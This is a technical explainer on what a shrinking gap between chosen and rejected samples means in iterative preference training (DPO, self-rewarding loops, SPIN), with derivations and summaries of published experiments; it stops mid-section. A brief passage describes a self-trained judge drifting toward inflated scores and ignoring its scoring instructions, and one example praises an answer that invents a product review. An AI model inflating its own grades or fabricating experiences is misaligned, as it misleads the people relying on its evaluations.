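# What a shrinking gap between chosen and rejected samples means in iterative preference training

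## How iterative preference training works

Iterative preference training improves a language model in rounds. In each round, the model answers a set of prompts, a judge (a person, another model or a program) picks out better and worse answers, and a training step makes the better ones more probable and the worse ones less probable. The updated model then generates the answers for the next round. Researchers developed the method in 2023 and 2024, first for chat models and soon afterwards for mathematics. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) uses several rounds of it to reduce sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear.

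Engineers who run such a loop usually log the gap, which is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's, averaged over the training pairs. The gap often shrinks round after round. The engineer then has to decide whether to continue, stop, or change the data, and the shrinking gap alone isn't enough to settle which.

In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran four rounds on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, and used an outside model, GPT-4o-mini, to score the pairs from every round. The gap shrank ninefold. Over the same rounds, the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4, rose from 11.0% after the first round to 19.7% after the fourth. Its score on a second benchmark, Arena-Hard, fell from 9.4 to 8.8 in the last round, which is within the margin of error. Stopping because the gap was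 shrinking would have left the win rate several points lower. Wang and colleagues reached a higher win rate, 29.4%, in two rounds and with about the same computation by changing where the two answers in each pair came from.

### From a preference to a gradient

The policy is the model in training, treated as a probability distribution that gives each possible answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The judge is whatever scores or compares the answers. A preference pair is one prompt with two answers, the chosen one $y_w$ and the rejected one $y_l$. The reference model is a frozen copy of the policy as it was when training started.

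Most of these loops use the loss function from *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023). In the older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first fitted a reward model, a network that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. They then used reinforcement learning to raise the policy's expected reward $r$, with a penalty, scaled by a number $\beta$, for drifting away from the reference model.

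DPO removes the reward model with a piece of algebra. The policy that makes the best trade between reward and drift has a known form: it gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Solving that for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ is a normalising constant that nobody can compute in practice. It depends only on the prompt, however, and a standard model of preferences, the Bradley–Terry model, needs only a difference of rewards. It puts the probability that a judge prefers one answer to another at $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Subtract the rewards of two answers to the same prompt and $Z(x)$ drops out. What remains is the implicit margin

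$$m = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right],$$

and the DPO loss for a pair is $-\log \sigma(m)$. Training lowers the loss by making the chosen answer gain probability, relative to the reference model, faster than the rejected one does.

The gradient shows what a single pair contributes to the update:

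$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\,\beta\;\underbrace{\sigma(-m)}_{\text{weight}}\;\underbrace{\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big]}_{\text{direction}}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The weight is large when the implicit margin is low or negative, meaning the policy has not yet learned to separate the pair in the right order. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, if training has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer by 10 and lowered that of the rejected answer by 10, the margin is 2 and the weight has fallen to about 0.12. If both had moved the wrong way by the same amount, the weight would be 0.88. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, the model's text could degenerate.

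The direction of the update is the difference between the two answers' log-probability gradients. If the answers were identical, it would be zero. If they differ only near the end, the terms from their shared opening cancel, and the update comes entirely from the tokens where they differ and those that follow. This may be useful when one wrong step spoils an otherwise good proof, but if the two endings are paraphrases of each other, there may be nothing worth learning from the pair.

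The judge's scores do not appear in these formulas. They only determine which answer is $y_w$ and which is $y_l$, so a pair scored 5 and 1 enters the loss in the same way as a pair scored 4.1 and 4.0. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) explains that the policy and the reference model are identical at the start of a round, so every pair has a margin of zero and a weight of one half. In that paper's simplified model, where an answer's log-probability change is linear in a set of features, the update on a pair points along the difference between the two answers' features. A smaller score gap therefore cannot weaken the first updates of a round by lowering the weight. It can weaken them only if the answers have also become alike in a way that shrinks the feature difference, and two answers with equal scores need not be alike.

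### Loops in which the model writes both answers

DPO originally trained a model once, on sampled pairs of answers that people had labeled. Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023) turned this into a loop in *Some things are more CRINGE than others* and named it Iterative DPO. They first trained a model on human comparisons for 10,000 instructions. That model then wrote four answers to each of 20,000 further prompts, a fixed reward model scored them, and the best and worst answers to each prompt became a new pair. Training on the old and new pairs together raised the win rate against an older OpenAI model from 50.2% to 53.6%.

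A month later, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) removed the outside judge in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on a few thousand human-written answers and on examples of how to grade an answer. A round of their self-rewarding loop then goes as follows.

1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts in the style of the human-written ones.
2. The current policy writes four answers to each prompt, with some randomness in the sampling so that they differ.
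3. The same policy grades each answer from 0 to 5, adding a point for each of five criteria such as relevance and clarity. The grades are noisy, so it grades every answer three times and the loop uses the average.
4. The answer with the highest grade becomes the chosen one and the answer with the lowest grade the rejected one. If the two grades are equal, the pair goes in the bin.
5. DPO trains the policy on the pairs, and the result is the policy for the next round.

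Yuan and colleagues ran this loop twice, using 3,964 preference pairs the first time and 6,942 the second. GPT-4 compared each new model's answers with those of the model before it. The new model won 55.5% of comparisons and lost 11.7% after the first round, and won 47.7% and lost 12.5% after the second. The rest were ties.

Almost every part of this loop changes between rounds. The current policy produces the chosen answers, the rejected answers and the grades, so a 4 in the second round may not stand for the same quality as a 4 in the first. The reference model usually changes too, because the policy at the end of one round becomes the reference for the next. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) points out that the training objective therefore differs from round to round, and that any error a policy has picked up from noisy labels passes into the next objective. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026)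 analyzes a close relative of DPO and proves that this kind of feedback can make the loop oscillate or collapse instead of settling down. The proof shows only that this can happen, and the loops in the experiments here ran for only a handful of rounds.

Other versions use the same sampling method but a different judge. In *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025) used a reward model that grades each step of a mathematical solution and gives the whole solution its lowest step grade. After every round, they had DeepSeek-V3, a stronger outside model, annotate new solutions and retrained the reward model on them. Their judge therefore also changes between rounds, but it learns from information outside the policy.

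In mathematics, a simple answer checker can also judge the samples. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) sampled 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 school problems, scored each solution 1 if its final answer matched the known one and 0 otherwise, and paired right solutions with wrong ones. (They also added a term to the loss that directly raises the probability of the chosen solution, because under plain DPO that probability tended to fall along with the rejected one's.) With such a checker, the judged gap is 1 for every pair in every round, so it cannot shrink, but the supply of pairs can run short. If the model solves a problem in all 30 attempts, there is no rejected answer and the loop skips the problem. Anticipating this, Pang and colleagues raised the sampling temperature, which controls randomness, from 0.8 to 1.3 for the third and fourth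 rounds in the hope of still getting enough wrong solutions.

### Self-play fine-tuning

Self-play fine-tuning, or SPIN, dates from the same month as the self-rewarding loop and broadly resembles it. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) starts from a model that has learned to imitate a dataset of prompts and good answers through supervised fine-tuning, then uses the same dataset again. For each prompt, the current policy writes one answer, which is paired as the rejected answer with the dataset's chosen one. Training on these pairs uses a loss of the same form as DPO's. *NeMo-Aligner* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an NVIDIA software toolkit that includes SPIN. In its implementation, the reference model supplies the rejected answers and stays frozen during a round, then takes on the newly trained policy's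 weights at the end. The policy then answers the same prompts again.

SPIN has no judge to check which answer is better. It always treats the dataset's answer as chosen and the model's own answer as rejected. This is reasonable at the start, when the dataset's answers are visibly better than the model's. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the fixed target was a set of answers from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues that OpenAI's models produced. They present the dataset as human-written, which it could be in principle.

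From the second round on, Chen and colleagues trained on the new rejected answers together with those from the previous round, 50,000 of each. Any gap averaged over this mixture lags behind the current policy, because half of the rejected answers are one round old.

### Why it matters whether the chosen answer moves

Suppose a reliable outside judge scores every answer on a scale that stays fixed between rounds. SPIN uses the same chosen answers in every round, so their scores do not change. If the gap shrinks, the model's own answers must have improved by exactly that amount, by the judge's standard. A gap of zero means the policy has matched its target on average, but does not mean it can't improve further. Nothing in the loss prevents the policy from overtaking the dataset on some prompts, and on those prompts the update would pull it back towards the worse answer. Chen and colleagues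 accept that a fixed target limits what the method can achieve.

In the self-rewarding loop, the same fall is much less informative. Suppose the chosen answers average 4.0 in the first round and the rejected ones 2.0. If the averages are 4.5 and 4.2 some rounds later, the model has improved a great deal and its worst answers are nearly as good as its best. If they are 3.4 and 3.1, its best answers have got worse and it now reliably produces mediocre text. The gap falls from 2.0 to 0.3 in both cases, because it measures the difference between two samples from the same policy and not how good either one is.

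If the policy grades its own answers, even the two averages are hard to compare across rounds because the grader has changed, so Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rescore all their pairs. To counter the shrinking gap, they kept the rejected side nearly fixed, using the worst of seven answers from the initial model unless the current policy had written something worse. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) includes a setup that always takes the chosen answers from the latest model and the rejected answers from the initial one, without a judge. When the rejected side is fixed, the gap widens as the model improves, so a narrowing gap would be a sign of decline, whereas in SPIN it is a sign of improvement.

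The rule "stop when the gap reaches zero" can therefore be sensible in one loop and useless in another. It fairly describes SPIN's goal. In the self-rewarding loop, the average gap in the model's own grades can never reach zero, because step 4 discards every tie and keeps only pairs with a positive gap.

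## What the gap measures and why it can shrink

So far, "gap" has meant the difference between the judge's scores for the chosen and rejected answers. Training logs and papers also use "gap" or "margin" for quantities computed from the policy's own probabilities, which can grow during a round even when the judge gives the two answers nearly equal scores. To interpret a shrinking margin, readers need to know which quantity it refers to.

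### Four quantities under one name

The judged gap is the one discussed so far. The policy's probabilities play no part in it.

The log-probability gap is $\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi(y_l \mid x)$, measured in nats. Lowering an answer's log-probability by one nat makes it about 2.7 times less likely. Every extra token lowers an answer's log-probability, so this gap depends heavily on length. If each token lowers it by one nat on average, a 400-token answer has a log-probability 100 nats lower than a 300-token answer, regardless of quality. Judges tend to favor long answers, so in a self-rewarding loop this gap may well be negative before training starts.

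The implicit margin is the quantity inside DPO's loss. Regrouping its terms gives

$$m = \beta\,(s_\theta - s_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $s_\theta$ is the log-probability gap under the policy and $s_{\text{ref}}$ is the same gap under the reference model. The margin is $\beta$ times the difference between the two, so it measures how far training has moved the gap from where the reference model had it. A pair can therefore have a healthy implicit margin while the policy still ranks it the wrong way round. Suppose the reference model put the rejected answer 50 nats ahead and training has closed 30 of them. With $\beta = 0.1$ the margin is 3, the gradient weight has dropped to about 0.05, and the rejected answer is still 20 nats ahead. This seems to be common. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) reports that most leading preference-tuned models gave the chosen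 answer the higher probability in fewer than 60% of pairs, and puts the blame on DPO's objective, which is poor at correcting even mild ranking errors in the reference model.

The last quantity is the distance between the answers' internal representations. A language model turns each token into a long vector of numbers at every layer, and the network treats two answers with similar vectors as similar texts. Wang and colleagues measured this similarity as the cosine similarity of last-layer vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way, and found that it rose over their four rounds. They also prove that the direction term of the DPO gradient is at most a constant times the distance between the two representations, but the constant depends on the pair, so halving the distance need not halve the gradient.

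| Quantity | During a round | From one round to the next |
|---|---|---|
| Judged gap | Constant if the loop scores its pairs once, before training | Follows the new answers, and the judge if that changes |
| Log-probability gap | Usually rises | Starts wherever the new pairs happen to lie |
| Implicit margin | Rises from its starting value | Returns to zero if the loop replaces the reference model |
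| Representation distance | Drifts as the network changes | Follows the new answers |

In theory, if a policy makes the best possible trade between reward and drift, its implicit margin equals the judged gap on every pair. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses this to estimate how much a model still has to learn from a pair, by subtracting the size of the implicit margin from the size of the judged gap. DPO's loss keeps falling as the implicit margin widens past the judged gap, so training does not stop when the two are equal.

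In practice, the implicit margin and the judged gap are often far apart. *Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) found only a weak correlation between them on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. Pairs with large positive implicit margins had judged gaps anywhere from strongly positive to strongly negative. The implicit margins were not just noise, because those from a one-billion-parameter model agreed well with those from a three-billion-parameter model. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) found that the implicit margin matched a reward model's preference in 54–55% of pairs selected for the smallest margins and 61–63% of pairs selected for the largest, where guessing would give 50%.

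When the policy and the reward model disagree, the reward model is sometimes wrong. Huang and colleagues show a pair in which the reward model scored the wrong answer 6.2 points higher, while the policy's implicit rewards favored the right answer by 5.5.

### Resetting the reference model

Replacing the reference model puts every implicit margin back to zero and every gradient weight back to one half, whatever the pair looks like.

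Suppose a round of DPO ends with an average implicit margin of 3. The policy then becomes the reference model for the next round, and the logged margin falls to zero even though the policy hasn't changed. Over several rounds, the logged margin repeatedly rises and resets. DPO gives less weight to pairs that the policy has already separated, but each reset undoes this reduction. If an old pair with a margin of 3 came back in the new round, its weight would jump from about 0.05 to 0.5, and training would resume pushing the two answers apart. The penalty for drift also restarts, because DPO now measures drift from the new reference model. Nothing in the loss then limits how far the policy can move from the original model over many rounds.

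The final margins of two rounds are comparable only if both rounds used the same $\beta$, learning rate and number of steps. Even then, a smaller final margin means only that training separated the new pairs less. The pairs may have been harder to separate, or the gradients of the two answers in each pair may have been nearly equal.

Huang and colleagues wanted to rank pairs by implicit margin before training on them, but resetting the reference makes every starting margin zero, whatever the pair, so the margins gave them no way to rank. They switched to the reward from SimPO, a relative of DPO, which divides an answer's log-probability by its length and has no reference model. Yang and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping one reference model, from before any preference training, through all their rounds. Their margins carry over between rounds, so a new pair can start with a margin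 well above or below zero. A small starting margin then means that preference training so far has done little to separate the two answers.

### A growing margin with both answers becoming less likely

The implicit margin is $\beta$ times the difference between the change in the chosen answer's log-probability and the change in the rejected answer's, so it can grow while both answers become less likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, if the chosen answer loses 10 nats and the rejected answer loses 40, the margin is $0.1 \times (-10 + 40) = 3.0$ and the weight is about 0.05. By DPO's standard the policy has learned this pair, even though the chosen answer is now about 22,000 times less likely than it was at the start.

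Researchers call this likelihood displacement, and it isn't rare. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) trained Pythia-410M, a small open model, on human comparisons of chat answers. The log-probability gap widened by 14.45 nats, but only because the chosen answers fell by 11.90 nats while the rejected ones fell by 26.35. Unrelated answers fell by 27.55, and the model's most likely output rose by 5.85. When the paper weakened the push against rejected answers that were already very improbable, the gap widened by only 8.5 to 8.9 nats, but the model was healthier. The chosen answers rose by a little over one nat, and the unrelated ones fell by less than four. *ACPO* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that handle images as well as text. Under standard DPO, the chosen answer's implicit reward rose briefly and then declined for the rest of training.

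Part of the decline follows from arithmetic. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, start from the identity

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi).$$

The KL divergence on the right measures how much two distributions differ. It is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise, so once the policy has changed at all, answers typical of the reference model must have lost log-probability on average. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen answers first, which makes those answers typical of it. In an experiment on summarizing Reddit posts, the implicit rewards of both chosen and rejected answers fell when this fine-tuning came first, while the reward of the chosen answers stayed above zero without it.

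In a loop where the model writes both answers, the identity applies directly because the reference model is the one that wrote them. In any round that changes the policy, the reference model's samples must lose log-probability on average. The chosen answers may still gain log-probability because they are a selected minority of those samples.

Whether they do depends on how alike the two answers are. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities. A small DPO step on one pair moves the parameters along $g_w - g_l$, which changes the log-probabilities in proportion to

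$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w) \propto \|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l, \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y_l) \propto g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2.$$

To first order, a training step changes the margin in proportion to $\|g_w - g_l\|^2$, where $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of the chosen and rejected answers' log-probabilities. This quantity is never negative, so the step cannot reduce the margin. But the chosen answer still loses probability whenever $g_w \cdot g_l$ exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$, which requires the two gradients to point in similar directions and the rejected answer's gradient to be longer. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) similarly derives that if the chosen answer has the smaller gradient, the rejected answer's probability is certain to fall, while the chosen answer's may or may not rise.

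*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) turns this into a score that researchers can compute before training. The score is the inner product of the two answers' summed hidden vectors, minus the squared length of the chosen answer's sum. It has the same form as the condition above, with hidden vectors in place of gradients, and pairs with high scores are the ones prone to displacement. In an experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a step that raised the probability of one answer also raised the probability of lightly edited versions of it. If the rejected answer is nearly a paraphrase of the chosen one, lowering its probability plausibly lowers the chosen answer's probability too. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that such pairs may still hold useful information, but that a margin-based loss is a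 bad way to extract it.

This is a problem for late rounds, in which the two answers tend to be more alike. One result is more encouraging for loops in which the model writes both answers. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, built a toy model with four prompts and ten possible responses. The chosen responses gained probability early in training and later lost it to responses that appeared in no pair. The effect was mild when the chosen and rejected responses both started out likely, as a model's own samples do, and the best response then reached a probability of about 0.6. They attribute the pattern to the slope of the loss with respect to the rejected response's probability, which they show grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. This explanation seems to me too strong for a real network, because the parameters act on log-probabilities, where the two answers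 get equal coefficients.

### Best-versus-worst pairs measure spread

The judged gap has its own arithmetic, which comes from pairing the best of $N$ sampled answers with the worst. Suppose the scores of those answers follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, the within-prompt spread. Each score is then $\mu + s z_i$, where $z_i$ is a standard normal number, and the expected gap is

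$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gap}] = \mathbb{E}\big[\max_i(\mu + s z_i)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\min_i(\mu + s z_i)\big] = 2s\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i z_i\big].$$

The mean cancels, so average quality doesn't affect the gap. The factor of 2 comes from the symmetry of the normal distribution. The expected gap is about 1.13 standard deviations for two samples, 2.06 for four, 2.70 for seven and 4.09 for thirty.

If the judge and the number of samples stay the same, a shrinking gap means that the answers to each prompt have become closer in score. The texts may still differ, since seven quite different essays can all deserve a 4.

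Real scores are rarely normally distributed, and the shape of the distribution affects the gap. Suppose six answers score about 4 and a seventh, which misreads the question, scores 1. The gap is about 3, and nearly all of it comes from the one bad answer. If the model learns to stop misreading questions, the gap mostly disappears, even though the model's best answers are no better or worse than before.

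If one judge picks the pairs and another measures the gap, the formula needs one more factor: the correlation $r$ between the two judges' scores for answers to the same prompt. For jointly normal scores, the expected gap is then $2rs\,\mathbb{E}[\max_i z_i]$, where $s$ is now the spread of the measuring judge's scores. Wang and colleagues had the policy pick the pairs and GPT-4o-mini measure the gap, so the ninefold fall they found could reflect a smaller spread in GPT-4o-mini's scores, a weaker correlation between its scores and the policy's, or both.

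### What judge noise does to the gap

Random judging errors inflate the gap, because the highest-scoring answer is usually a good one that was also scored too high, and the lowest-scoring answer is usually a bad one that was also scored too low. The following figures are illustrative calculations that assume seven samples per prompt, normally distributed quality with spread $s$, and independent judging errors with standard deviation $n = 0.3$.

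The observed scores have a spread of $\sqrt{s^2 + n^2}$, so the observed gap is $2.70\sqrt{s^2 + n^2}$. Only a fraction $s^2/(s^2+n^2)$ of this gap is a real difference in quality. For two random samples, the judge picks the better one with probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac1\pi\arctan(s/n)$.

| True spread | Observed gap | True gap | Correct labels, two random samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.82 | 2.59 | 91% |
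| 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 69% |

The observed gap falls to about a third of its former size, while the true gap falls to less than an eighth. An engineer who watches only the logged gap would underestimate how much the true gap has shrunk. If the spread fell to zero, so that all seven answers were equally good, noise alone would still produce an observed gap of 0.81, and the labels would be random.

Taking the best and worst of seven prevents some labeling errors, because extreme scores are less likely to be in the wrong order. Under the same assumptions, at a spread of 0.2, the label on a best-versus-worst pair is right nearly 90% of the time, compared with 69% for a random pair.

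Averaging several judgments also helps. With eleven independent judgments per answer, the noise falls from 0.3 to 0.09. At a spread of 0.2, the true gap rises from 0.30 to 0.49, but the observed gap falls from 0.98 to 0.59. So when a loop switches to a less noisy judge, its observed gap can shrink while its training pairs get better. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) describes a self-rewarding loop that averaged eleven judgments per answer. In early experiments, using more than eleven did not bring closer agreement with human judgments. This is expected if some errors are shared, since a judge that overrates long answers will do so every time.

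### Other reasons for a smaller gap

On a five-point scale, an excellent answer and a very good one can both get a 5, and as the model improves, more of its answers get the top score. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* lists this among its limitations. Small differences in quality often produced ties, and further improvement became hard to detect as answers approached the maximum score. The model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, an outside measure, still rose from 25.5% to 39.4% over four rounds.

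Discarding ties can also hide a shrinking gap. Suppose a judge gives whole-number scores, 80% of prompts end in a tie, and the other 20% have a gap of 1. A loop that discards ties logs an average gap of 1, while the average over all prompts is 0.2. The number of discarded prompts is then more informative than the logged gap.

A change in the judge can compress the scores of answers that haven't changed. The meta-rewarding loop also trains the model as a judge, by having it compare pairs of its own judgments and learn from the one it picks. These comparisons soon became biased toward the judgment with the higher score, which won 63% of the time in the first round and almost 98% in the second. The judge learned to give higher scores as a result. Its average on a fixed set of answers from the original model rose from 4.1 to over 4.7 in two rounds, which left much less room below the maximum.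 It also began to give scores such as 4.75 and 4.9, against its instructions, which restored some of the lost resolution. Rescoring old answers with the new judge reveals this kind of drift.

The gap also depends on the prompts. If nearly every answer to an easy prompt is good, the spread is small, so a round with more easy prompts has a smaller average gap. The share of easy prompts can grow because a prompt generator drifts towards simple questions. It can also grow when the prompts stay the same, because questions that were hard for the first model are easy for the fourth.

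Sampling fewer answers shrinks the gap even if their spread stays the same. Going from seven samples to four cuts the expected gap by about 24%. Near-duplicates have much the same effect, since seven samples with only four distinct answers offer little more choice than four samples. The meta-rewarding loop filtered out exact duplicates, which numbered at most about 50 among 35,000 answers in a typical round, but such a filter misses paraphrases.

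Finally, a loop may not pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. To stop answers from growing longer every round, the meta-rewarding loop chose the shortest answer from a band of scores near the top and rejected the longest from a band near the bottom. A parameter $\rho$ sets the width of each band as a fraction of the distance between the best and worst scores, so the gap in a training pair can be as small as $1 - 2\rho$ times that distance. In the fourth round $\rho$ was 0.4, so the selection rule alone could reduce the gap to a fifth of that distance.

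## The case that a smaller gap means better negatives

A model may learn more from a rejected answer that is nearly as good as the chosen one than from an obviously bad one. Researchers call such an answer a hard negative if it is worse in a way the model can learn from. If the rejected answers in a training loop became hard negatives, the gap would shrink even though training was going well. An engineer who widened the gap again would then discard the most useful pairs.

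### Why a close pair could teach more

Suppose a model is learning to solve word problems. In the first round, its worst answers come from misreading the question. Three rounds later, it reads nearly every question correctly, and its worst answers contain a single arithmetic error. Using these answers as the rejected samples trains the model on mistakes it still makes, rather than on a skill it already has. They also score higher than the misreadings did, so the gap is smaller.

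DPO's gradient gives more weight to the same pairs, without any data filtering. Late in a round, a pair with an implicit margin of 5 has a weight of about 0.007, and a pair with a margin of 0.2 has a weight of 0.45. If the two answers' gradients differ by the same amount in both pairs, the second pair moves the model nearly seventy times as far.

A close pair can also give a more specific training signal. A clear essay and a page of repeated words differ in grammar, relevance, tone and almost everything else, and the update acts on all these differences at once. Two solutions that share an opening differ only in what follows it.

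If this is right, deliberately narrowing the gap while keeping everything else the same should produce a better model. Several groups have tried this, and their results at first seem to contradict each other.

### Shrinking the margin with noise

SPIN always treats the dataset's answer as the chosen one. Yang, Le and colleagues (*Dynamic Noise Preference Optimization*, 2025) tested how often that is justified. They ran SPIN on Zephyr-7B, a seven-billion-parameter chat model, and had GPT-4o-mini score the model's answers and the dataset's from 0 to 100. In every round, about 30% of the model's answers scored at least as high as the dataset's.

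The 30% figure is somewhat suspect because it depends on what GPT-4o-mini rewards. One prompt asks for a review of a recently bought piece of clothing. The dataset's answer says that the assistant can't buy or review clothes. The model's answer invents a blouse and praises its fit and color, and the paper presents this answer as the better one.

Yang, Le and colleagues also plotted log-probabilities. After the first round, the model's answers from consecutive rounds had nearly identical log-probability distributions, which stayed far from that of the dataset's answers. They conclude that the model was stuck. The benchmark results are consistent with this. The average over six tests of knowledge and reasoning rose from 58.7% to 59.6% in the first round, fell to 58.6% by the third and stayed there in the fourth. So a wide log-probability gap doesn't guarantee that training is improving the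 model.

The distance from the dataset is weaker evidence of a problem, because a model almost by definition assigns its own samples a high probability and usually assigns text from elsewhere a lower one, regardless of quality. A model could match the dataset's quality on every prompt and still show this distance.

Their remedy, DNPO, has two parts. One is relabeling, in which GPT-4o-mini scores both answers to each prompt and the higher-scoring answer becomes the chosen one, whoever wrote it.

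The other part of DNPO shrinks the implicit margin by adding random noise to the reference model's logits, the raw scores it converts into token probabilities, for the rejected answer only. The noise averages zero, but it still lowers the answer's log-probability on average, because random changes to the logits tend to increase the sum that normalizes the probabilities. This lowers the margin, because the reference model's log-probability for the rejected answer enters the margin with a plus sign. A small trainable layer sets how much noise each token gets. At every step, training updates this layer to reduce the margin and the policy to increase it, and a penalty on the variance stops the noise from growing without limit.

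Yang, Le and colleagues justify the noise by arguing that a large initial margin between the two answers keeps the loss small and the gradient weak. This can't be right as stated, because the large margin in their plots is a log-probability gap, while DPO's gradient weight depends on the implicit margin. That weight starts every round at one half because the reference is reset. The gradient may still weaken later in a round. Answers that are easy to tell apart probably separate within a few steps, and DNPO makes three passes over its data in each round, so the weights could be small for much of the round.

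The noise does raise the weight, within limits. Suppose it lowers the reference model's log-probability for the rejected answer by 10 nats. With $\beta = 0.1$, the pair then starts the round with a margin of −1 and a weight of 0.73. To bring the weight down to 0.12, training has to widen the log-probability gap by 30 nats, instead of the 20 needed without noise. DNPO therefore makes larger updates on the same pairs, and for longer. The text of the rejected answer is unchanged, so it is no harder than before, and DNPO's success is only indirect evidence about hard negatives.

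The gains are modest. Yang, Le and colleagues tested relabeling and noise separately on Zephyr-7B over three successive rounds, with plain SPIN as the baseline. Relabeling added 0.7, 1.0 and 0.2 percentage points to the benchmark average, and noise added 1.2, 1.2 and 0.6. Noise of a fixed size, with nothing trained to shrink the margin, added 0.6, 0.8 and 0.1. With both relabeling and noise used in every round, the average rose to 61.2%, while SPIN stayed near 58.6%.

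Under DNPO, the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers overlapped more with every round, so the gap narrowed while the model improved. But relabeling would produce some overlap by itself. Once the labels on a sizable share of the pairs have been swapped, the chosen and rejected answers are both mixtures of dataset text and model text, so their log-probabilities are bound to be more similar.

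### Pairs the policy has not separated

Anyone who pays for labels has to decide which pairs are worth labeling. In their annotation study, Yang, Cui and colleagues sampled eight answers to each prompt from a Llama 3 8B model that had already been through one stage of DPO. From the 28 possible pairs for each prompt, they selected the one with the smallest implicit margin, the one with the largest, or a random one. A reward model called PairRM then judged which answer in that pair was better.

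Training on the pairs with the smallest margins gave the best model, and training on those with the largest gave the worst. Ranking pairs across the whole dataset produced the same order. Adding the 5,000 pairs with the smallest margins markedly improved a model trained on the 15,000 with the largest, whereas adding the 5,000 with the largest worsened a model trained on the 15,000 with the smallest. Over three further rounds of 5,000 pairs each, random selection raised the win rate for a round or two before it fell, while selecting the smallest margins kept raising it.

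This is the best experimental support for the favorable reading, but two answers with a small implicit margin can still differ greatly in quality.

Yang, Cui and colleagues suggest that the model learns more from pairs it is uncertain about, and that a model trained on the largest margins overfits to pairs it already ranks with confidence. The second explanation seems at least as likely as the first. Uncertainty can't account for the whole effect, because the labels are almost equally informative for the smallest and largest margins. The policy predicted about 54.5% of labels correctly on the smallest-margin pairs, which means each label carries about 0.99 bits of information, and about 62% on the largest-margin pairs, which means each carries about 0.96.

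They also varied how a fixed labeling budget was spread over the rounds. Starting with 15,000 prompts and tapering to 5,000 gave a 13.5% win rate according to GPT-4, while the reverse schedule gave 12.1%. If later pairs were more instructive, the reverse schedule should have done better. But an early improvement also raises the quality of every later round's answers, so the result shows only that late pairs weren't valuable enough to justify saving labels for them, not that they are poor.

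Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, also look at the policy's own margin, but they treat a small one as a sign that the label may be wrong. Some relatives of DPO subtract a fixed target margin from the policy's margin inside the loss, which keeps a pair's weight high until the policy separates the pair by at least that much. Sun and colleagues give each pair its own target, lower where the policy's margin is small and higher where it is large. This reduces training on close pairs and continues it on pairs the policy already separates, the reverse of DPO's usual emphasis. They show that the method is approximately label smoothing, which treats each label as possibly wrong, with a higher assumed chance of error for closer pairs.

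Adapting SimPO's target margin in this way improved benchmark scores for two models. Each training pair consisted of the best and worst of five answers sampled from the model, as scored by a reward model called ArmoRM. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which corrects for the judge's preference for long answers, rose from 34.1% to 39.0%, but the uncorrected win rate rose by only one point. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the Arena-Hard score rose from 20.7% to 22.9%.

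### Moving the rejected answer up the judge's scale

The judged gap is easier to set directly. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, sampled 200 answers per prompt, scored them with ArmoRM, and computed the mean and standard deviation of the scores for each prompt. They then marked seven positions: the highest score, the lowest, the mean, and the points one and two standard deviations above and below the mean. These positions give 21 possible pairings. For each of four starting models, they trained a separate model on each pairing, 84 models in all.

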